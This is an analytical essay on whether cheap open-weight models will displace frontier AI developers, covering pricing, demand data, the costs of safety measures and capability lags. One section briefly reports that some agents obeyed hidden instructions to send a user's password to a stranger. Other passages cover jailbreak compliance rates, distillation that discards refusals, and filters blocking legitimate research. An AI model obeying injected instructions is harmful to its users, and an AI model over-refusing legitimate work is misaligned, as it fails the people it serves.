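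- Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, trained Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 itself and gave it a button to call Claude Fable 5 when a task looks hard.
- Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks of many steps), has Fable plan the work, open-weight models do it, and OpenAI's Sol review the results.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, priced the same job, writing a new web browser, in two ways. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing everything, the bill was just over $10,000. When Composer, a model of Cursor's own, shared the work with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, it was $1,339.

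The Cursor comparison covers only one job, and Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells Composer. But even in the cheaper version, Anthropic was paid for part of the work. The same is true of Harvey's and Telnyx's arrangements, which would be pointless if the cheap model could do everything.

To see how routing affects a frontier developer's revenue, suppose that a cheap model charges $1 per task and a frontier model charges $10, and that the cheap model tries every task first and passes on the 20% it can't handle. The average task then costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = $3 instead of $10. The frontier developer does only a fifth of the tasks but receives two thirds of the customer's spending. Averaged over all the customer's tasks, its revenue falls from $10 to $2 per task, so the customer would have to bring five times as many tasks to restore the developer's original revenue.

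Cheaper entrants and frontier developers can therefore coexist despite routing if the volume of work grows fast enough, and it has been growing very fast. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, draws a comparison with the spread of open-source software in the 1990s. Free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, which needed databases and cloud computing that companies could charge for, although established vendors had expected free substitutes to wipe out their profits. Most customers also lacked the engineers to turn free code into a working system. Taboga concedes that vendors whose main product became free suffered, and that open-weight models come from companies with large training budgets rather than from volunteers.

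A customer that routes tasks between models also gives the frontier developer less security than an exclusive customer would. The 20% can shrink to 5% as the cheap model improves, and once a router is in place, the customer can keep testing which tasks the cheap model can handle. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, adds that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. If a tuned open model is nearly as good, a customer can use it to bargain without switching. Frontier developers could thus coexist with cheaper rivals but be left with customers' hardest tasks and much thinner margins.

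Model costs can put strong pressure on buyers, as they did at Harvey. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that these costs drove Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June, so it was spending about $1.50 to deliver each dollar of service. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

### Whether buyers still pay for better models

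The best available test of whether buyers have more capability than they need uses purchases instead of interviews. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked every model version sold on the OpenRouter marketplace each week from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's capability doesn't change after release, so if buyers had all the capability they wanted, an ageing frontier version should keep its customers when a stronger rival appears at a similar price.

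The median frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from other developers accounted for roughly four fifths of that loss, and price cuts on older versions for almost none. Some of the newer versions were cheaper as well as better, so Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of capability while holding price, speed and several other features constant. Their unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ from one another.

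The results vary a great deal by use:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a frontier version's share to halve | Effect on share of one standard deviation more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 | about 21 times larger |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 | about 8 times |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 | about 6 times |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 | about 9 times |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | about 6 times |
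| Health | 0.8% | 38 | about 5 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | less than 2 times, and possibly no effect |

(The last column uses data from April 2024 to May 2025, when the marketplace itemised every model.)

Trivia is the clearest case of buyers who do not care about further improvement, and it was probably an easy task from the start. Translation buyers favoured more capable models when choosing. They do not abandon ageing versions, which could suggest that they already have more capability than they need, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a new model keeps gaining translation users for most of its first year, which hides any later decline. Translation, health and trivia together make up less than 2% of the tokens, while programming, where buyers pursue improvements most strongly, makes up half.

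Price data from the same marketplace fit badly with the idea that the typical buyer there already had enough capability. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year. Buyers who wanted nothing better could have taken that whole fall as savings, but the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year, so they put most of the gain into better models. A change in what people use models for could account for part of the gap between the two rates, because coding agents came to dominate the largest applications over the period.

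One trend does favour premise 1. Across the whole marketplace, a standard deviation of extra capability made a version's share about 24 times larger before May 2025 and about 13 times larger afterwards. Spreading overshoot would weaken the response to capability in this way, but the change also coincided with traffic concentrating on a few frontier versions of similar ability. The effect is still very large, though worth tracking for further decline.

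*State of AI* (2026), an earlier analysis of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Cheap models are often weaker, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price, and it predates the rush to open models in mid-2026. Still, it suggests that most buyers then chose models for reasons other than price.

No model is capable enough yet for the hardest work. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes Harvey's results on 100 tasks from its own legal benchmark. A version of Kimi tuned for legal work fully passed 15% of them at a total cost of $84, and Anthropic's Opus passed 14% at $954. Kimi therefore cost about $6 per passed task and Opus about $68, which is a strong reason to buy Kimi. But both models did not fully pass about 85% of the tasks, so lawyers still had plenty of use for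 a better one. A cheap model can win customers by matching the leader, even when buyers need more capability than either model offers.

Buyers' needs also grow as models improve, because buyers start to attempt longer tasks. By contrast, a disk drive that exceeded the needs of a desktop computer did not usually give its owner new things to do with the computer. On a 50-step task, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes without a mistake in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is about 61%. An improvement that is hard to notice in a single answer can therefore decide whether the agent is worth using.

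The frontier developers' revenue is consistent with this. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Growth had been faster before, and Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to Fable's rules on retaining data, a possible summer lull, and customers who disliked several recent Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Customers who leave for a better model do not already have more capability than they need.

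A company's revenue can keep growing as it signs up new customers, even if existing ones lose interest in each improvement. Anthropic's figures therefore rule out a general collapse in demand, but not the possibility that some of its buyers already have more capability than they need.

### Token shares and market shares

Much of the discussion of displacement relies on token shares, which have fallen sharply for the leading developers. Taboga estimates that the closed models (those whose weights are not public) of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. Usage of these models grew nearly fortyfold over those eighteen months, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Their share fell because usage of other models grew faster, especially after January 2026.

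A share of tokens is not a share of revenue. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 in which closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. If that ratio still held and everyone else charged the open-model price, 23% of the tokens would bring in

(0.23 × 6) / (0.23 × 6 + 0.77) ≈ 64% of the revenue.

The true figure depends on current prices and on how much of the traffic is free.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Zhang and colleagues describe its customers as application developers who want the freedom to switch. It excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own products, including ChatGPT. Some of the growth in cheap models there may come from price-conscious buyers who joined OpenRouter to get them. TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* has a headline about Google, OpenAI and Anthropic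 being driven out of "the open market", but the fall it reports in the American share, from about 70% to 30%, comes from a Juniper Research study of OpenRouter. Juniper describes two markets emerging, one driven by price and the other by quality.

Several other widely repeated figures also come from OpenRouter, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Tan's 58% for open models in August, up from 10% a year earlier, covers the marketplace's American users. The Next Web's 57% for Chinese models covers American firms using it in a single week of July.

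Vercel, which runs a competing gateway for software developers, provides separate evidence. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) cites Vercel's own index, in which open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, up from 7% in December. So the shift is real and very fast among developers who buy through gateways.

*maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* says that the "token-volume mix" of Chinese open-weight models reached 68%, and attributes this to analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence. It names neither the platform nor the total that the 68% is a share of, so the figure could describe one gateway or one group of customers. It therefore deserves no weight as evidence about the AI market.

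OpenAI and Anthropic still receive a large share of companies' AI spending, according to 机器之心, and companies still rely heavily on frontier models for their most complex coding, reasoning and research.

### Mukunda's case for AI as a disruptive market

Gautam Mukunda argues in a Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, that if Christensen's theory applies anywhere, it applies to AI. Much of the argument rests on frontier developers' high costs and how quickly cheap models catch up. But both would be reasons to expect strong competition from cheaper models even if every buyer wanted a better model, so premise 1 needs separate evidence.

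Mukunda's evidence is GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model that OpenAI retired despite protests. Some users had preferred its warmth to the greater ability of its successor, GPT-5. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 800,000 people, still chose it each day, and Mukunda regards them as customers who already had more capability than they needed. They did turn down a more capable model they could have used, but they wanted a pleasant manner, which a developer can also provide in a frontier model. Mukunda's argument also requires a majority of the market, and these people were only 0.1% of one product's users.

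Mukunda's account of using Claude, however, suggests that buyers can still use more capability. Mukunda now gives it tasks that would have been unthinkable a year earlier and uses ten times as many tokens. Buyers who have enough capability may already account for most tasks, as Tinder's estimate suggests, but there is little sign so far that they account for most spending. That is enough to put the low-priced tasks at risk, but it doesn't support premise 1 strongly enough to conclude that the frontier developers would lose most of their customers.

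Mukunda exempts artificial general intelligence from the argument. If it arrived, Mukunda writes, conventional economics might stop making sense, or several firms that had each spent hundreds of billions of dollars might split the value. Without such a sudden leap, Mukunda expects the theory to apply in full. This overlooks that buyers' needs will rise along with the models if each ordinary improvement keeps making longer and more valuable tasks possible. The main market can then stay out of overshoot for years without a leap.

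## Why cheaper models are cheap, and what caution costs

Premise 2 of the displacement argument is that entrants sell their models for much less and can do so partly because they are less cautious. The price difference is easy to check because developers publish their prices, but its causes are harder to establish because developers keep most of their costs secret.

### Prices at the end of 2026

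Developers quote prices per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and charge more for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text a customer sends). In July 2026, output from Anthropic's Fable cost about 57 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on prices of $50 and about 87 cents per million tokens reported in *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*.

Anthropic and DeepSeek have both changed their prices since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current version at $40, and OpenAI charges the same for its best model, as Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro at $1.98, doubling to $3.96 during weekday office hours in Beijing. An American company that buys during its own office hours therefore pays about 20 times as much for Fable as for V4-Pro. The price gap has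 narrowed mostly because DeepSeek more than doubled its price, while Anthropic cut Fable's by a fifth.

The table sets these models beside others that Anthropic, OpenAI and two Chinese developers sell.

| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
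| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (off-peak) | DeepSeek | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Anthropic and OpenAI sell both the cheapest and the most expensive models in this list. Haiku's low price, however, rises fivefold beyond 100,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*).

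Output prices alone are a poor guide to the bill for coding agents. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, and developers charge a much lower rate, called the cache-read rate, for text the model has just processed. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that cache reads make up 96–99% of what these agents consume. Take a made-up job with 100 million tokens of cache reads, 2 million of fresh input and 1 million of output:

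Fable 5.2: 100 × $0.20 + 2 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $76

V4-Pro, off-peak: 100 × $0.022 + 2 × $0.66 + 1 × $1.98 = $5.50

Fable costs about 14 times as much as V4-Pro for this job, and the gap was far wider in the summer. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5's cache reads at $1 in June, and *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) lists V4-Pro's at less than half a cent in early August. At those prices, the job would have cost $170 with Fable and $2.10 with V4-Pro, making Fable 81 times as expensive.

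Fable and V4-Pro also differ in ability, so part of the price difference pays for a more capable model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, allows a closer comparison. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53 each) and behind Opus 5.5 (58). Kimi costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's Sol. Among lower-tier models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 in August, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). So for models of similar ability, entrants charge perhaps half as much as established developers, and sometimes the same amount.

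Some cost gaps remain very large. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports a research firm's finding that DeepSeek's V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper than Fable 5 to run through a set of benchmark tests. The finding predates DeepSeek's price increase and compares the cost of running the tests, not the models' scores.

### How much of the gap safety could explain

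Suppose that safety accounted for a quarter of the $50 that Fable cost in July. Without it Anthropic could have charged $37.50, which is still 43 times DeepSeek's 87 cents. To explain the whole gap, safety would have had to make up

(50 − 0.87) / 50 ≈ 98%

of the price. At today's prices the figure is 95%, or 90% when DeepSeek charges its peak rate.

Even a quarter is probably too high an estimate. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the company never did so.

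If Anthropic earns a large margin on Fable, safety could be a bigger share of its costs than of its price. Suppose a model sells for $50 and costs $20 to develop and provide, with half of that $20 spent on safety. If the company dropped the safety work and passed on the whole saving, the price would fall to $40. The $30 margin would still keep the price high, and a company can cut its margin without cutting its safety work.

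Anthropic's own prices also suggest that safeguards aren't a large part of what customers pay for. Fable's output costs 80 times as much as Haiku's, even though the same company sells both models and has one safety staff. That gap is wider than the current one between Fable and V4-Pro. The comparison isn't perfect, because a weaker model is less useful to someone planning an attack, so Haiku probably needs less testing. In June, Anthropic also charged the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5, a model in limited release. Anthropic now offers the Mythos line to approved security teams for work that Fable's safeguards would restrict. If safeguards were a large part of the price, one would expect customers who get fewer of them to pay less.

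OpenAI has made a model cheaper and more restricted at the same time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that the release cut Astra's price by a fifth and introduced stricter safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI expects these safeguards to get in the way of some legitimate security research.

### Where the rest of the gap comes from

V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so other companies can run it and sell access, and their prices help to separate the causes. In June DeepSeek charged 87 cents for a million output tokens, while the hosting companies Fireworks AI and Novita AI charged $3.48 and $3.38 for the same model, according to LLM Reference. Fireworks is a Californian company that has to pay for chips and power but did not pay to develop the model. Its price splits the gap between Fable and DeepSeek into two factors:

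50 / 0.87 = (50 / 3.48) × (3.48 / 0.87) ≈ 14 × 4

The 14-fold gap is between two American sellers of different models, so cheap Chinese electricity can't explain it. It must come from the models' running costs, Anthropic's research spending, its margin and safety. The 4-fold gap is between two sellers of the same model, and it reflects either lower running costs at DeepSeek or a willingness to earn very little. This split is rough because the hosts may have copied their $3.48 price from DeepSeek, which launched V4-Pro at that price in April, as Willison noted at the time.

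Model design explains some of the 14-fold difference. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. This design, called a mixture of experts, has many specialised parts and a small program that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek has also worked on the cost of rereading text. V4.1-Flash charges $0.003 per million tokens for cache reads outside peak hours, and Fable's rate is 67 times higher. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, attributes DeepSeek's low rate partly to an architecture built for the purpose.

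Size alone doesn't set the price, though. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. That is nearly twice as many as V4-Pro, but K3.1 Pro's output costs five times as much. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the size of their models secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the price gap with cheaper models comes from size. Anthropic has, however, attributed Opus 5.5's lower price to the model needing less computation.

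Savings on hardware and power fall mostly within the factor of 4. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* reports that electricity is cheaper in China and that new data centres meet less local opposition. It also quotes George Chen, of the consultancy Asia Group, as saying that a Chinese AI company can buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. Local chips are less powerful, so the saving on a given amount of computation is much smaller than tenfold. American export controls may have helped indirectly, by forcing Chinese developers to get more out of inferior chips.

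Outsiders can't easily tell how much of DeepSeek's low price was a subsidy. Chinese developers accept thin margins to win customers, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes price cuts of up to 99% within six months. DeepSeek's later price rise suggests that the 87-cent price was partly promotional. DeepSeek may also have been short of computing power, which would explain why it charges double during Chinese office hours. Some of the discounting seems to have ended by November. TMTPost's *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始* declared that the price war among Chinese developers was over and that a contest to cut costs had begun, and Zhou describes at least one Chinese developer that has decided to charge frontier prices for frontier ability.

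American developers subsidise customers too. The chief executive of Pylon, which makes customer-support software, estimated that Pylon received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor in 2026. Some customers therefore pay less than the list price for the expensive models.

Competition among hosts pushes open-weight prices down further. In October, 31 providers offered V4.1-Flash, with advertised output prices starting at 18 cents, less than a third of DeepSeek's own off-peak price, according to ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Prices also change often. Overfeed's *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) reports 47 changes in 91 days to the OpenRouter price of V4-Pro's April version. A host that charges much more than its running costs will lose customers to another host selling the same model. The owner of a closed model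 has no rival selling that model, so it can charge enough to cover research, safety and profit. Publishing the weights therefore makes a model cheap to buy, however carefully its developer tested it.

### The dispute over distillation

An entrant can also save on research by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale.

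Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers from using it to build competing models. The dispute is therefore largely about permission and how much distillation has helped the entrants. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed some of the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

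Copying can be very cheap compared with the research it replaces. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third developer, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, at the $25 per million that Anthropic then charged for its Opus models, the answers would have cost

16 million × 2,000 × $25 / 1 million = $800,000.

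The length of the answers is a guess, but even if they were ten times as long, the bill would be tiny compared with the cost of developing Claude.

Distillation doesn't reduce the electricity or chips needed to run a model of a given size, so it can't directly explain the low prices that hosts charge. But it lets an entrant spend less on research and train a small model to do work that used to require a large one. A developer can also use it to copy a model's abilities without its caution, by training on the useful answers and discarding the refusals.

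### What caution costs

No leading developer publishes its spending on safety staff, the share of its computing power used for safety, the full cost of testing a model before release, or the revenue it loses by refusing customers. Researchers have measured some of the smaller costs.

Safety research is largely a fixed cost, so it is a much heavier burden for a small, careful company than for a market leader. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year. If it employed 1,000 safety researchers at $1 million a year each, including the computers they use, they would cost 1.5% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $1 billion would have to spend all of it on the same team.

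**Evaluations.** Automated tests are cheap to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000 in total. Those benchmarks measured usefulness, but many tests for dangerous abilities work the same way. Skilled human testers cost more. For its 2025 paper on misuse filters, Anthropic had outsiders spend over 3,000 hours trying to break one. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is about $900,000, a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. The weeks that testing adds before a release may matter more than the expense.

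**Misuse filters** are the best-measured item. A filter is an additional model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first strong version, which the company trained on artificial examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The filter cut the success rate of a set of automated attempts to get round Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

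The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needed far less computing. Its first check reads the main model's internal signals, which the model has to compute anyway, so it adds very little work. Only suspicious conversations go on to the full filter, which uses much more computing. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%, and the filter refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, or one in 2,000.

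If Fable's $50 consisted entirely of running costs, the 2025 filter would account for about $9.60 of it (50 × 0.237 / 1.237) and the 2026 filter for about 50 cents. Both amounts are far too small to explain a gap of $49.

The refusal rates may understate how often the filters now in use block legitimate requests. Both papers dealt mainly with weapons, such as biological and chemical ones, while Fable's safeguards also cover cyberattacks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 passes many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Opus models. It also had to revise Fable 5's biology filter to reduce false alarms substantially, so the earlier version must have blocked a good deal of legitimate work. An average of one failed request in 2,000 across all customers matters little to a drug company if many of its own requests fail.

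The **alignment tax** is the loss of capability, speed or convenience caused by making a model safer. An early measurement comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the methods used in ChatGPT. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing used to train the original model. This extra training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in some of the original training data recovered most of the lost performance.

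In later studies, how much safety training weakened a model's reasoning depended on the method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, taught models trained to reason step by step to refuse harmful requests, which made them safer but worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught refusal by training only a small set of added parameters, and found that this made models about as safe with little or no loss of reasoning.

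Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough estimate of how much safeguards lower a current product's performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. If the safeguards are the only relevant difference between the two, they lowered Fable's score by 0.7 percentage points.

**Inconvenience.** Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and some companies' privacy rules forbid such retention. Mowshowitz gave this as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Such a rule loses Anthropic sales without raising its prices, and the loss could easily exceed what it spends on filters. So if caution puts a developer at a disadvantage, limits on how customers can use its models probably matter more than price.

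### Whether cheap models are less safe

If entrants saved a lot by being careless, their models should at least do badly in safety tests, and some do. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for evading safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an order to send a user's password to a stranger.

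Those are large differences, although the models are now more than a year old and the tester belongs to a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival. The same evaluation also undermined DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. After counting the tokens each model needed to do the work, the centre found that GPT-5-mini, a small and safer OpenAI model, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

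The centre's later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but that it still trailed the leading American models and was heavily censored in Chinese. Neither finding shows how easily someone could misuse the model. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) says Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of its newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. China Daily is a state newspaper, and anyone who has a model's weights can try to train such limits away. Still, a developer that cared only about price would have had no reason to impose them.

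The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades correspond only loosely to model prices. The three highest-graded developers also sell the most expensive models, but Z.ai got a better grade than xAI even though Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost less than half as much as the nearest Anthropic equivalent. Nine companies are too few to establish much, and because the institute graded companies rather than individual models, its grades can't distinguish Haiku from Fable.

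Low prices and weak safeguards go together to some extent, mostly because both are connected with open weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hosts compete to offer it, which lowers the price. Each host also decides whether to run filters, so the developer can't enforce its own. Not filtering saves the developer perhaps 1% of its computing bill, which has almost no effect on the price.

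Low prices may also make developers less cautious. A developer that sells its product for barely more than it costs to run has little money for safety staff, especially if its revenue is small. If so, entrants are less cautious partly because their models are cheap, which reverses the causation in premise 2. The threat to a careful developer would then come from falling margins across the market, which it could not restore by cutting its safety spending.

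## Whether entrants move up and incumbents fail to respond

Premise 3 is that the entrants' models improve until they serve the main market, and premise 4 is that the incumbents do not respond in time. The faster the entrants improve, the less time the incumbents have to respond, so the two premises need testing together.

### How far behind the entrants are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

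The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other researchers have measured the lag on different tests. Two works come from the research institute Epoch AI: *Open-weight models* collects its findings on several kinds of task, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in five fields. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

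| Type of test | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
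| Five fields, some with private questions, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

Much of the spread comes from whether developers could see the questions in advance. A developer can train its model for a public test, or include the questions in its training data by accident. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro matched American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4-Pro scored 97% on one public mathematics test, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% compared with 78% on a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another.

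CAISI is not a neutral judge of DeepSeek, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server lowers the score.

Open-weight models fall further behind on long, difficult tasks. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on short hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports tests that gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.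 Kimi K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company's network, completing 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The trend is unclear. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. In hacking, however, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

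Mozilla gives the best case for convergence. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling for the closed models, so at those rates the open models would catch up in

0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

Such extrapolations are fragile. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* derived that date from the trend in an Artificial Analysis index. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that same day.

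Entrants have clearly moved up in absolute terms. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu that GLM-5.2 matched Claude on about 70% of his daily work.

But the main market's demands rise too. On OpenRouter, the median frontier version loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks, mostly to newer models. Raschka's 93-day lag is about thirteen weeks, so by the time an open-weight model matches a frontier version, many of the buyers who wanted the best have already left that version for a better one. Christensen's entrants only had to meet most customers' needs, not catch the leader. Premise 3 holds for buyers whose needs have stopped growing, but much less well for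 programmers, who make up half of OpenRouter's traffic and still pay for each improvement.

### What speeds catching up and what slows it

Followers benefit from knowing what works. In *Old Moats for New Models*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out that Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They add that patents protect such work poorly and that engineers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Distillation also speeds up copying.

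Followers also need less computing power to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150. (Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.)

However, a leader can use the same cost-saving methods and still has more computing power to spend on the next model. Limited computing power is the main constraint on Chinese entrants, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips for both training and running models. Publishing a model's weights gets around the limit on running it, since American hosts can use chips that the Chinese developer couldn't buy, but the developer still has to train the model on the chips it has.

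Access to chips alone doesn't determine how developers rank, though. Export controls don't restrict Amazon, yet its Ergo trails the frontier by about twice as much as Moonshot's Kimi does.

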